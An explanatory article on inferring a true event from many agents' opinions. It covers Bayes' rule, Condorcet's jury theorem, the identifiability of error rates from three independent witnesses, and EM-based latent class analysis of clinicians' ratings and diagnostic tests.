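# When a true event can be inferred from many agents' opinions

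## What it means to infer an event from opinions

Inferring an event from opinions is a problem in probability and statistics. An observer tries to work out a fact they cannot check, using only reports about it from several people, instruments or programs. Courts face this problem when they weigh the testimony of witnesses, and doctors face it when diagnostic tests disagree. Mathematicians have studied it since at least 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published an *Essai* on the probability that a majority decides correctly.

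Agents' opinions alone may not reveal the true event, because the agents may all be lying. Nötzel and Swetly (2014), in *Deducing Truth from Correlation*, acknowledge this and look for assumptions that make the inference possible. Informally, they assume that each agent's opinion is correlated with the event, however slightly, and that the agents do not conspire. Most of the difficulty in the subject is working out what these two conditions mean and when they hold.

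### Two witnesses at a junction

An investigator wants to find out about a hidden event, whether a van ran a red light. No camera was working, so she has only the bystanders, who are the agents. Each bystander has a signal, which is private evidence such as a glimpse of the lights or the sound of brakes. Each then gives a report, which is what they tell the investigator, such as a plain "yes" or a probability. The report can differ from the signal, since a witness may lie or turn a faint impression into a definite yes.

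The investigator starts with a prior, which is her probability for the event before she hears any witness, say 20%. She also needs to know how each witness tends to report. Ana, the first witness, says "yes" 80% of the time when a van has run the light and 20% of the time when it has not. These two figures are likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes a likelihood as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data. Here, that means the probability of the report given the event, while the investigator wants the probability of the event given the report.

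Bayes' rule gets her from one to the other, and it is easiest to use in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the report. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the event happened, divided by its probability if the event did not. Ana's "yes" has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. Ben, the second witness, is right 75% of the time whatever the state of the light, so his "yes" has a ratio of 3. If he agrees with Ana, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If he says "no", the ratio is one third, and the investigator ends at 25%, slightly above the 20% she started with.

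Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form for developing an intuition for the strength of evidence. On the log-odds scale, Ana's "yes" adds log 4 and Ben's adds log 3, whatever the prior was.

A witness whose likelihood ratio is 1 adds no support, and neither do fifty such witnesses, because multiplying the odds by 1 fifty times leaves them unchanged. Philosophers long disagreed about this. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement among rather unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable, provided each witness has at least some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independent witnesses need no initial credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* credits Erik Olsson with a general proof in 2002 that Lewis was right, if "independent" has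 its standard probabilistic meaning. Michael Huemer, who had earlier argued for Lewis's side, later rejected the standard definitions of independence and found weaker ones under which reports that look worthless individually can, but need not, support a story together.

Lewis also saw that agreement can be strong evidence because false witnesses have many false stories to choose from, so two of them rarely choose the same one. Suppose the investigator wants to know which of 100 vans in a fleet was at the junction, and all are equally likely initially. A witness names the right van only 30% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other 99. If one such witness names van 37, the probability that it was there is 30%. If a second, independent witness also names van 37, the probability rises to about 95%. Agreement is much weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because there is only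 one wrong answer and all mistaken witnesses give it.

### Why good opinions are correlated

The calculation for Ana and Ben multiplied their two likelihood ratios. This is valid only if the witnesses are independent in a particular sense, which people often confuse with a simpler one.

The simpler sense is that Ben's report is no more predictable after hearing Ana's than before. This is false for any pair of decent witnesses. Before Ana speaks, the investigator should expect a "yes" from Ben with probability 35% (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25). After Ana's "yes", the probability is 50%. It rises because Ana's report makes it more likely that the van ran the light, which makes a "yes" from Ben more likely even though the two have not communicated. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) remark in *Independent Opinions?* that opinions are "typically (indeed, hopefully) correlated with the state", meaning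 the truth of the matter. Opinions are therefore usually correlated with each other, and a crowd whose opinions showed no correlation at all would generally know nothing about the matter.

The multiplication requires conditional independence, which means that, given the truth, one agent's report carries no further information about another's. Ben says "yes" 75% of the time if the van ran the light and 25% of the time if it did not, whether Ana said "yes" or "no". Their errors are unrelated, and their reports are correlated only because both depend on the truth.

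Witnesses who are kept apart can still have dependent opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish causal independence, where agents do not affect each other, from probabilistic independence. In their example, jurors see more good in a defendant when the sun is out. If the defendant is in fact innocent, one juror's vote for innocence still makes a second such vote more likely, even if the jurors have never spoken, because it raises the probability that the weather is fine. Any common cause other than the truth itself can have the same effect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists many, including shared evidence, a shared language and a noisy or overheated room.

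Copying is the extreme case. Henrion described it in 1987, in an example that *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (2013) discusses. A listener hears on the radio that the Chernobyl accident may have killed several thousand people, and gives the claim little credence. Other stations and the newspapers then report it too, and the listener's belief rises. A couple of days later the listener learns that every outlet relied on one wire-service report, itself based on a single unconfirmed telephone interview, and the belief drops back. In the junction example, suppose Ben saw nothing and repeats whatever Ana says. Once Ana says "yes", Ben is certain to say "yes" too, whatever the light was doing, so his answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the investigator should stay at 50%. If the two witnesses are independent, the investigator should be at 75%. She hears "yes"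 twice in both cases, so she can distinguish them only if she knows how the witnesses formed their opinions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

When many witnesses are equally skilled, the obvious method is to take the majority opinion, and Condorcet's theorem describes how well this works. Suppose each witness is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the others. Then as the group grows (keeping the number odd to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 1.

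If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.648 in a group of 3, about 0.75 in a group of 11 and about 0.98 in a group of 101. If voters are only slightly better than chance, the majority's accuracy still rises with group size, but more slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group size at which the majority's accuracy passes 80%: 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, 71 at 55%, 1,771 at 51% and 7,083 at 50.5%.

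The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Independent voters behave like repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth, so in a very large group the share of correct votes settles close to p, and p is above one half. The steady improvement on the way there takes another argument. Add two voters to an odd group. They can change the outcome only if a single vote decided it. They rescue a wrong majority if both are right, and spoil a right one if both are wrong. For a group of 2k+1 voters, the net gain in accuracy works out as

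C(2k+1, k) × pᵏ⁺¹ × (1−p)ᵏ⁺¹ × (2p−1)

where C(2k+1, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of 2k+1. Going from one voter to three at p = 0.6, the gain is 1 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, which takes 0.6 to 0.648. The sign depends entirely on the last factor, 2p−1.

When p is below one half, that factor is negative, and each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.352 for 3 voters, about 0.25 for 11 and about 0.02 for 101. Weisstein notes in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the best jury in this case has one member. According to Urken in *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, Condorcet repeatedly insists that the competence of the voters matters more than any other structural factor in voting.

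Anyone who counts votes has already assumed that the agents beat chance. An observer who knew that they were right 40% of the time could take the minority's answer, but she cannot learn their accuracy from their votes alone. Two independent voters who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of questions (0.36 + 0.16), and so do two who are each right 40% of the time. More generally, swapping the names "ran the light" and "did not" throughout turns a crowd of honest witnesses into a crowd of consistent liars with exactly the same pattern of reports. An observer needs some outside assumption to resolve this relabelling ambiguity.

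"Beating chance" also requires more than a good overall record. If 95% of vans stop at the light, a witness who always says the van stopped is right 95% of the time without looking, but the report provides no evidence because its likelihood ratio is 1. The version of the theorem that conditions on the truth therefore requires voters to be right more than half the time both when the event happened and when it did not.

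If voters are independent, each is right 60% of the time, and the prior is even, then by Bayes' rule each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. Only the margin matters, not the total number of votes. The majority's answer has a 60% chance of being right after a 6–5 vote or a 51–50 vote, and about a 99% chance after a 56–45 vote. If the voters differ in skill but are still independent, the best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. The weight is zero for a voter who is right half the time and negative for one who is usually wrong.

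The theorem's conclusion that a huge crowd is almost never wrong is much harder to accept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as untenable. Suppose a low sun dazzles every witness on one afternoon in five. Each witness is right 70% of the time on clear afternoons and 20% on dazzling ones, which averages 60%. If we condition only on the truth about the van, the witnesses are competent but their errors are correlated. If we also condition on the glare, their errors are independent, but they are worse than chance on dazzling afternoons. Either way, one of Condorcet's two premises, competence and independence, fails. An enormous crowd of these witnesses is right on about 80% of afternoons, and adding more people doesn't change that.

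### What the observer has to work with

We took Ana's 80% and Ben's 75% as given. In practice, an observer often has no questions with known answers on which to test the agents. Combining reports without such questions is called unsupervised aggregation, and what the observer can infer this way depends on the data she has collected.

She may have the same agents' answers to many questions, such as the same bystanders' reports on a year of crossings. She can then see who agrees with whom and how often, which gives her information about who is reliable. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) uses this set-up with language models as the agents. Each model picks one answer from a finite list for each question, or abstains. Beliefs about which answers are true affect beliefs about which models are reliable, and vice versa.

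She may instead have a single question and a probability from each agent, with no track record. Suppose two people each put the chance that the van ran the light at 70%, starting from a common prior of 50%. If they reasoned well from separate evidence, each contributes a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and together they justify a probability of about 84%. If they reasoned well from the same evidence, the answer is 70%. She can't tell which case applies from the two probabilities alone. She also has to trust that both people are well calibrated, meaning that the claims they rate at 70% prove true about 70% of the time, because she can't check this from one question.

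Or she may have a single question and ask each agent for a first-order belief about the event and a second-order belief about what the other agents will answer. A bystander who had the only clear view of the lights might say "yes, it ran the red" and predict that most people there will say "no". The prediction gives her a clue, missing from a count of yes and no answers, about how the crowd formed its opinions.

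### How often, and which time

Learning how often something happens is different from learning what happened on one occasion. Suppose Ana watches the junction all year and says "yes" for 32% of the vans. If a share p of them really ran the light, she should say "yes" for a share 0.8p + 0.2(1−p), which is 0.2 + 0.6p. Setting this equal to 0.32 gives p = 0.2. One mediocre witness is therefore enough to estimate the yearly rate, and with unlimited data the rate is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of reports fixes it uniquely. But the chance that any single van ran the light, given that Ana said "yes", is still only 50%. Another year of watching would make the estimated rate more precise, but it would not help us judge a single van more confidently, which requires more witnesses to the same crossing.

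The calculation works because Ana says "yes" more often as violations become more frequent. If she were right exactly half the time, she would say "yes" for half the vans at every value of p, so p could not be inferred from her answers. Nötzel and Swetly state this condition in general form by requiring the matrix of an agent's error probabilities to be invertible. Their method recovers both the distribution of the events, p, and the agents' error rates. To restore the individual items, they point to an existing algorithm called the discrete universal denoiser, which cleans up a corrupted sequence but requires the parameters of the noise. Their method can supply those parameters if there is more than one agent.

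## Three witnesses whose reliability is unknown

The investigator could estimate the yearly rate of violations from Ana's reports because she knew how often Ana errs. Nötzel and Swetly consider an observer who does not know how reliable any agent is or how often each event happens. She has only a long record of what several agents reported about the same events. They prove that three agents are enough for her to recover the frequencies of the events and every agent's error rates, except that the events' names may be swapped.

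### Why two witnesses are too few

Write x for the true event and p(x) for its probability, and write w_k(y|x) for the probability that agent k reports y when the truth is x. The probability q that K agents give a particular combination of reports is then

q(y₁, …, y_K) = Σₓ p(x) × w₁(y₁|x) × … × w_K(y_K|x)

For each possible truth, the formula multiplies the chance of that truth by the chance of each agent's report given that truth, then adds the results. Multiplying the agents' terms requires conditional independence. The observer can estimate q by counting how often each combination of reports occurs. She wants to recover p and w from q, which is possible only if no other p and w give the same q.

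With Ana and Ben, other values give the same q. If 20% of vans run the light and the two witnesses err as before, both say "yes" for 16% of vans, only Ana does for 16%, only Ben does for 19%, and neither does for 49%. The four percentages are the same if Ana never errs, 32% of vans run the light, and Ben says "yes" for half of those and about 28% of the rest. They can also be the same if Ben never errs and 35% of vans run the light. Nötzel and Swetly show that practically any record from two agents can be explained this way, by assuming that one agent never errs and attributing every disagreement to the other's errors.

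Counting unknowns suggests why a third agent might help. For a yes-or-no event, p is one unknown, and each agent adds two more, the chance of a "yes" when the event is true and the chance of a "yes" when it is false. With two agents there are five unknowns. Their reports have four possible combinations, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the observer has only three independent numbers. With three agents there are seven unknowns, and the eight possible combinations give seven independent numbers.

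Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes an example of Goodman's with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many solutions fit them.

### Reading accuracy from agreement

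At another junction, half of all vans run the light. Cleo judges 90% of vans correctly, Dan 80% and Eve 60%, and each is equally accurate whether or not the van ran the light. The investigator knows all of this except the three accuracies. She sees that Cleo and Dan agree on 74% of vans, Cleo and Eve on 58%, and Dan and Eve on 56%.

If "yes" is coded as +1 and "no" as −1, the product of two witnesses' reports is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. With an even split between "yes" and "no", the average of this product is the correlation between their reports. It is 0.48 for Cleo and Dan, 0.16 for Cleo and Eve, and 0.12 for Dan and Eve.

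Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, work on the same problem for online workers who label data for pay. They define an agent's reliability θ as twice the accuracy minus 1, so a coin-tosser has θ = 0, an infallible agent has θ = 1 and an agent who is always wrong has θ = −1. Cleo's is 0.8, Dan's 0.6 and Eve's 0.2. When errors are independent, the correlation between two agents is the product of their reliabilities. To isolate Cleo, multiply the two correlations that involve her and divide by the one that doesn't. Dan's and Eve's reliabilities cancel:

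Cleo: θ² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so θ = 0.8

Dan: θ² = 0.48 × 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.36, so θ = 0.6

Eve: θ² = 0.16 × 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.04, so θ = 0.2

Converting back gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, and the investigator never had to learn the truth about a single van.

But each square root can be positive or negative. If the reliabilities were −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, the correlations would be exactly the same, but all three witnesses would be wrong more often than right, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%. This is the relabelling ambiguity again. The three signs can only flip together, because if Cleo alone were a liar, her correlations with Dan and Eve would be negative. We can therefore infer from the reports which witnesses are on the same side, but not which side is honest.

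Choosing between the two solutions requires an assumption from outside the reports, and the assumptions that different authors use can lead to different choices. Nötzel and Swetly assume that the observer knows the order of the events' frequencies, for example that fewer vans run the light than stop. This doesn't help at a junction where equal numbers do each. Bonald and Combes assume that the agents' reliabilities add up to more than zero. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) suggests assuming that most agents beat chance. Suppose one witness is right 90% of the time and two are right 40% of the time. Their reliabilities are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, which sum to 0.4, so Bonald and Combes's assumption selects the correct solution, while the assumption that most agents beat chance selects its mirror image.

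### What the third witness adds

Unlike this symmetrical example, the theorem allows any number L of possible events and a different error rate for each agent, event and wrong answer. Nötzel and Swetly prove that with three or more agents there are exactly L! solutions, one for each way of shuffling the events' names. There are two solutions when L is 2, as with a yes-or-no question, and six when L is 3.

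The inference requires that the agents' errors be independent given the truth and that every event have a positive probability. Each agent must also choose among as many answers as there are events, and the matrix of that agent's error probabilities must be invertible. For a yes-or-no event, invertibility only means that the agent says "yes" at different rates in the two states. A witness who is right 51% of the time therefore qualifies, as does one who usually lies. With more events, it means that no event's distribution of answers is a linear combination of the distributions for the other events.

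In the example with Cleo, Dan and Eve, the investigator needed only pairwise agreements because she already knew the prior and knew that each witness was equally accurate in both states. This left three unknowns for three correlations. Without that knowledge there are four more unknowns, so she has to use four more numbers, which are each witness's overall rate of "yes" answers and how often all three say "yes" together.

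The proof shows why the three-way frequencies matter. Any set of probabilities that fits the pairwise frequencies as well as the true set does must be a rotation of the true set, once both are suitably rescaled. Infinitely many rotations fit the pairwise frequencies, but the three-way frequencies rule out all except those that only swap names. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) similarly shows that, for any larger group of yes-or-no agents, the average answers, pairwise covariances and three-way covariances together determine the prior and each agent's accuracy in each state.

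### An older theorem

Nötzel and Swetly write that, to their knowledge, nobody had asked when such a system can be inverted and how many independent observations that takes. They call the answer, exactly three, surprising. The mathematics is sound, but the main result was already known.

Joseph Kruskal published a theorem about three-way tables in 1977, and Allman and colleagues restated it for hidden events in 2009. It uses what is now called the Kruskal rank of an agent's error matrix, in which each row lists the probabilities of the agent's answers to one event. The rank is the largest number I such that any I rows are linearly independent. If there are r possible events, all with positive probability, and the three agents' ranks satisfy

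I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the record determines the frequencies and all the error rates, up to a swap of names. An invertible matrix has the full rank r, so three invertible agents give 3r, which is at least 2r + 2 whenever there are two or more events. Nötzel and Swetly's theorem for three agents is therefore a special case. Kruskal's condition is also more lenient. If there are three events, two agents with invertible matrices and one who can only say "yes" or "no" have ranks 3, 3 and 2, which is just enough, as long as the yes-or-no agent responds differently to each event.

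Kruskal also pointed out that two-way tables have no unique solution, so the negative half of the result is as old as the positive half. Nötzel and Swetly do not cite Kruskal. Other researchers use Kruskal's theorem routinely, and *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) bases its uniqueness proof on it.

Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012) gave a practical procedure in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, extending a technique that Chang had published in 1996 for models of evolution. One of their applications is sorting documents by topic, where the topic is the hidden event and three words from the document take the place of the agents. In the junction example, the procedure uses two two-by-two tables of Cleo's and Dan's joint answers, the first for all vans and the second for only those where Eve said "yes". Both tables show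 shares of all vans. Multiplying the second table by the inverse of the first gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, 0.6 and 0.4, are Eve's chances of saying "yes" in the two states. Its eigenvectors have entries in the ratios 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, which are Cleo's odds of saying "yes" in those states. The method needs no trial and error, and Anandkumar and colleagues prove that the amount of data it requires grows only polynomially with the number of hidden classes.

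Allman and colleagues also showed that when there are r possible events and each agent can only say "yes" or "no", 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 agents suffice, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a fleet of 100 vans, 15 such witnesses would be enough to recover the frequencies and the error rates, and fewer might do. This guarantee is "generic", meaning that it can fail for special combinations of error rates, but those combinations are a vanishingly small share of the possibilities.

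### A distinction that every agent misses

So far the observer has known how many events there are. Nötzel and Swetly also consider the case where there are more than she thinks. Suppose vans cross on red, amber or green, and every witness says "it should have stopped" equally often for red and for amber. Their reports then perfectly fit a world with only two events. Nötzel and Swetly call this a "perfect conspiracy", although the witnesses need not have communicated or intended anything. The observer cannot tell red from amber using these reports, however many witnesses of the same kind she adds.

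Their rule of thumb is that if the record fits the smaller number of events, either that number is right or all the agents share a blind spot. They advise a wary observer to add agents in the hope of finding one without the blind spot. But one such agent isn't enough to expose the problem, because a distinction affects how often agents agree only if at least two of them respond to it. Suppose Dan responds differently to red and amber while Cleo and Eve do not. Among the vans that crossed on either colour, Dan's answers vary with the colour and theirs don't, so his answers are still independent of theirs and the two-event model still fits.

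Another kind of information loss is easier to repair, by adding witnesses. If a witness says "yes" for 90% of vans that cross on red, 50% on amber and 10% on green, they will say "yes" half the time whether every van crosses on amber or the vans are split equally between red and green. Two independent witnesses of this kind both say "yes" for 25% of vans in the amber case and 41% in the split case, so an observer who knows their error rates can distinguish the cases by counting how often both say "yes". Nötzel and Swetly call this effect "activation" and prove that enough agents of the same kind will always produce it, provided that no two events lead to identical responses.

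### How many questions it takes

Identifiability assumes unlimited data. Nötzel and Swetly leave open whether a small error in the observed frequencies could produce a large error in the answer, but it can when the agents are weak. Over T questions, an observed correlation typically misses its true value by about 1/√T, which is 0.05 for 400 vans. If the correlation between Dan and Eve is measured as 0.17 instead of 0.12, and the other two are exact, the formula gives Cleo an accuracy of 84%. If it is measured as 0.07, the formula gives an impossible 102%.

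Correlations are products of reliabilities, so they shrink much faster than the reliabilities do. Three witnesses who are each right 60% of the time have correlations of 0.04, and it takes about 625 questions to bring the typical error down to the size of the correlation. At 55% it takes 10,000 questions, and at 51% more than six million. Bonald and Combes prove that for any method, the number of questions must grow as 1/a⁴, where a measures the reliability of the most informative agents. Halving a therefore multiplies the required number of questions by 16.

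Choosing between the honest solution and its mirror image can be harder still. In one of Bonald and Combes's simulations, two workers are right 95% of the time, two are right 5% of the time, and the other 46 are right about 51% of the time. The first four cancel out, so the choice between the two solutions depends on the other 46. Even with 10,000 tasks, a method that refines its estimates with EM, an iterative algorithm, got 40% of the answers wrong. Bonald and Combes's own method, which applies the formula above to each worker's most informative pair of colleagues, got 19% wrong, compared with 18% for a perfectly informed observer.

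### From three agents to a crowd

With a hundred agents there are thousands of triples, and the observer needs a way to use them all together. Parisi and colleagues put the covariances between all pairs of agents into one matrix. They measure an agent by balanced accuracy π, the average of the agent's accuracy when the event happened and when it did not. For independent errors, the covariance between agents i and j is

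(2πᵢ − 1) × (2πⱼ − 1) × (1 − b²)

where b is the difference between the probabilities of the two events. Apart from its diagonal, this matrix is just a list of numbers multiplied by itself, with one number for each agent. Linear algebra recovers such a list, up to scale and sign, as the matrix's leading eigenvector. Sorting its entries ranks the agents from best to worst.

An investigator can rank the witnesses without knowing the prior, but needs it to calculate their accuracies. If only 20% of vans ran the light, then b = −0.6 and every covariance would be 64% of its value at an even split. An investigator who wrongly assumed an even split would put Cleo's accuracy at 82% instead of 90%. The investigator can estimate the prior from the three-way covariances.

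Parisi and colleagues then take a vote weighted by the eigenvector's entries and call this method the spectral meta-learner. These weights are close to optimal when the agents' accuracies are near chance. In simulations, 100 agents with balanced accuracies from 30% to 80% answered 600 questions. The best agent had the largest weight at least 80% of the time and was almost always among the top five.

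They also tested the method against a cartel, a group of agents who all aim at the same false target. If the target is unrelated to the truth and the cartel is weak enough, the leading eigenvector gives its members no weight, given unlimited data. With a cartel of 20%, the weighted vote was still nearly perfect, while a simple majority did clearly worse. The cartel is weak enough if the sum of (2π − 1)² over its members is smaller than the same sum over the honest agents, where π measures how closely an agent follows its target, which for honest agents is the truth. Even a small cartel can violate this condition. An honest agent who is right 60% of the time contributes 0.04, while a cartel member who always follows the target contributes 1. Three such members would outweigh 67 honest agents, and the leading eigenvector would track the cartel's target. A simple majority would hardly change,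 because the cartel has only three votes out of 70.

Sevüktekin and Singer (2023), in *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation*, use a simpler measure. They score each agent by how often the agent agrees with the majority of the others. If an agent is right with probability p and the majority of the agent's peers is right with probability P, the expected score is

p × P + (1 − p) × (1 − P)

because the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. As long as every agent beats chance, the scores put the agents in the correct order, but they understate how good each one is. If a coin toss settles ties, Cleo's peers are right 70% of the time, and the scores for Cleo, Dan and Eve are 66%, 65% and 57%. Cleo's lead over Dan has shrunk from ten points to one, because Cleo loses credit whenever Dan and Eve are wrong.

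This distortion matters less in a large group whose majority is nearly always right. Sevüktekin and Singer ran synthetic experiments with 10 to 75 agents whose accuracies ranged from 50% to 90%, and weighting votes by these scores worked almost as well as weighting them by the true accuracies. When the accuracies ranged from 15% to 90%, the scores did clearly worse than the true accuracies, though the gap narrowed as the group grew.

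All these tests used simulated agents whose errors were independent, apart from the cartel's shared target. Results on real data are much more mixed. Bonald and Combes compared their method with a simple majority on six sets of labels from paid workers. Their method cut the error rate from 14% to 3% on one set and from 24% to 18% on another, and it stayed within two percentage points of the majority on three more. On the last set, the majority was wrong 10% of the time and their method 38%. Another method, which relies on an eigenvector, was wrong 89% of the time on that set. Reversing all its answers would give an error rate of 11%, close to the majority's, so it had probably settled on the mirror solution.

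Parisi and colleagues applied 33 machine-learning programs to 17 datasets and found that the theory worked best where its assumptions roughly held. In some datasets, many programs made identical errors. When errors are independent, a single eigenvector accounts for nearly all of the pattern in the covariances. The researchers suggest treating a lower share as a warning sign. The share was only about half where several programs did poorly.

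### One van at a time

Even if the investigator knows exactly how accurate Cleo, Dan and Eve are, the answer for any single van remains uncertain, as it did with Ana. Cleo's report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 9, Dan's by 4 and Eve's by 1.5. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand and all three say "yes", the odds of "yes" are 54 to 1, or about 98%. If only Cleo says "yes", the odds are 9 to 6, or 60%.

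Cleo's report outweighs the other two combined, so the best rule is to always follow Cleo, which is right for 90% of vans. A simple majority of the three is right for 87.6%. Weights based on agreement with peers do no better than the majority here, because they understate Cleo's accuracy so much that Dan and Eve can outvote her.

More reports on the same van would reduce the uncertainty, but reports from less accurate witnesses would reduce it slowly. Sevüktekin and Singer prove that, when the accuracies are known and the prior is even, the best rule's chance of error is at most the product of √(4p(1 − p)) over all the agents, where p is each agent's chance of being right. An agent who is right 90% of the time multiplies this bound by 0.6, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies it by 0.98. A hundred witnesses like Eve would only bring the bound down to 13%.

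## Clinicians and medical tests with no known correct answer

Doctors often have to judge how reliable a test is without knowing which patients are ill. The usual way to evaluate a new test is to compare it with a gold standard, a method accurate enough to be treated as the truth. For many diseases the gold standard is too expensive or dangerous to use widely, and some diseases have none. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard.

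When researchers evaluate a new test using an imperfect older test as the gold standard, they count the older test's mistakes against the new one. A new test that never erred would appear to err every time the old one did. Researchers can instead treat the disease as a hidden (latent) event and every test or clinician as a fallible agent, as in the three-witness theorem. Medical statisticians call this latent class analysis.

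### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual clinicians make mistakes in patients' records. Their best-known data come from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before an operation, on a scale from 1 to 4. Nobody had a correct answer to compare the ratings with. All five anaesthetists worked from the same standard form for each patient. Four rated each form once, and the fifth rated it three times, several weeks apart.

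In the notation of the three-witness theorem, p(x) is now the share of patients whose true class is x, and w_k(y|x) is the probability that anaesthetist k gives the rating y to a patient of class x. If the observer knew these numbers, Bayes' rule would give her the probability that a patient belongs to class x:

p(x) × w₁(y₁|x) × … × w_K(y_K|x), divided by the sum of the same product over all classes

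If she knew the patients' classes instead, she could find the error rates by counting. She knows neither, so Dawid and Skene alternate between the two calculations. This is the EM algorithm, short for expectation–maximisation:

1. Start with vote shares. If two of three raters put a patient in class 1, give that class a probability of 2/3.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of patients, and count how often each rater gives each rating to each class. This gives the error matrices and the share of patients in each class.
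3. Use Bayes' rule to recompute every patient's class probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three doctors, Fay, Gus and Hal, classify four patients as high or low risk.

| Patient | Fay | Gus | Hal | Chance of high risk, from votes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | high | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | high | high | low | 67% | 93% |
| 3 | low | low | high | 33% | 7% |
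| 4 | low | low | low | 0% | 2% |

The starting probabilities add up to 2, so the first estimate is that two of the four patients are high risk. Fay said "high" for patients 1 and 2, whose starting probabilities add up to 1 + 2/3, so Fay's estimated chance of recognising a high-risk patient is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6. Gus's is the same. Hal said "high" for patients 1 and 3, so Hal's is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. Each clinician has the same estimated chance of recognising a low-risk patient. For patient 2, Fay's and Gus's ratings each multiply the odds of high risk by 5, and Hal's halves them. The prior odds are even, so the new odds are 12.5 to 1, or 93%.

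The next round raises the estimate for patient 2 above 99%. The estimates eventually settle at 100% accuracy for Fay and Gus and 50% for Hal. Four patients are too few to justify that much confidence. Fay and Gus never disagreed, and if their errors are independent, the most likely explanation is that neither makes any. But the table would look the same if Gus had copied Fay.

Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" method. Each round makes the observed ratings at least as probable under the estimates as they were before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better only than those close to it. Starting from vote shares also resolves the relabelling ambiguity, because it assumes that the majority is usually right. If we started from the reversed shares, the procedure would reach the mirror-image solution, in which Fay and Gus are always wrong.

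### What the fitted model says about the anaesthetists

In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted a Bayesian version of the model to the ratings of the same 45 patients. They estimate that about 37% of such patients belong to class 1, 41% to class 2, 14% to class 3 and 7% to class 4. They also estimate that all five anaesthetists are fairly accurate and that most of their errors are by a single point, although one anaesthetist rates 31% of class 2 patients as 3.

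The anaesthetist who rated each form three times appears the most accurate overall, and recognises 85% of class 2 patients, compared with 58% to 73% for the others. This lead may be partly an artefact, because the model treats the three ratings as independent given the patient's class. If the anaesthetist misreads a form in the same way each time, the model counts the agreement between those ratings as evidence of accuracy.

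For 40 of the 45 patients, the model leaves almost no doubt about the class. Patient 3 is the most disputed, with a 62% chance of being in class 2 and a 38% chance of being in class 1. Patient 38 has a 70% chance of class 2 and a 30% chance of class 3. These figures allow for uncertainty about the anaesthetists' error rates. Pullin and colleagues also used optimisation, which, like EM, finds a single best set of error rates and treats them as exact. This raised patient 3's chance of being in class 2 to 98% and patient 38's to nearly 100%.

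The error rates are also uncertain. Walter and Irwig count 63 unknowns, three for the shares of the classes and twelve for each anaesthetist, and warn that the estimates are likely to be very unstable unless the sample is very large. Class 4, for example, is the most probable class for only one of the 45 patients. The chance that the apparently best anaesthetist recognises class 4 is estimated at 69% in the Bayesian fit and 97% in the other. Pullin and colleagues start both fits from the same weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time, but the first figure is an average over plausible values and the second is the single most probable value. With so few class 4 patients, the average and the most probable value can differ widely.

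Estimating a full error matrix for each rater is still worthwhile, because raters can differ in how readily they give a diagnosis as well as in skill. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to five dentists' judgements of whether X-rays showed tooth decay. The model estimated that four of them recognised at least 90% of healthy teeth but only 41% to 71% of decayed ones, while the fifth recognised 91% of decayed teeth but only 69% of healthy ones. A single accuracy score for each dentist would not show this difference.

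### Two tests in two populations

A hospital may have only two tests for a disease, an old one and a new one, and their results on one population are not enough to determine how reliable each test is. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if doctors use both in two populations with different rates of disease.

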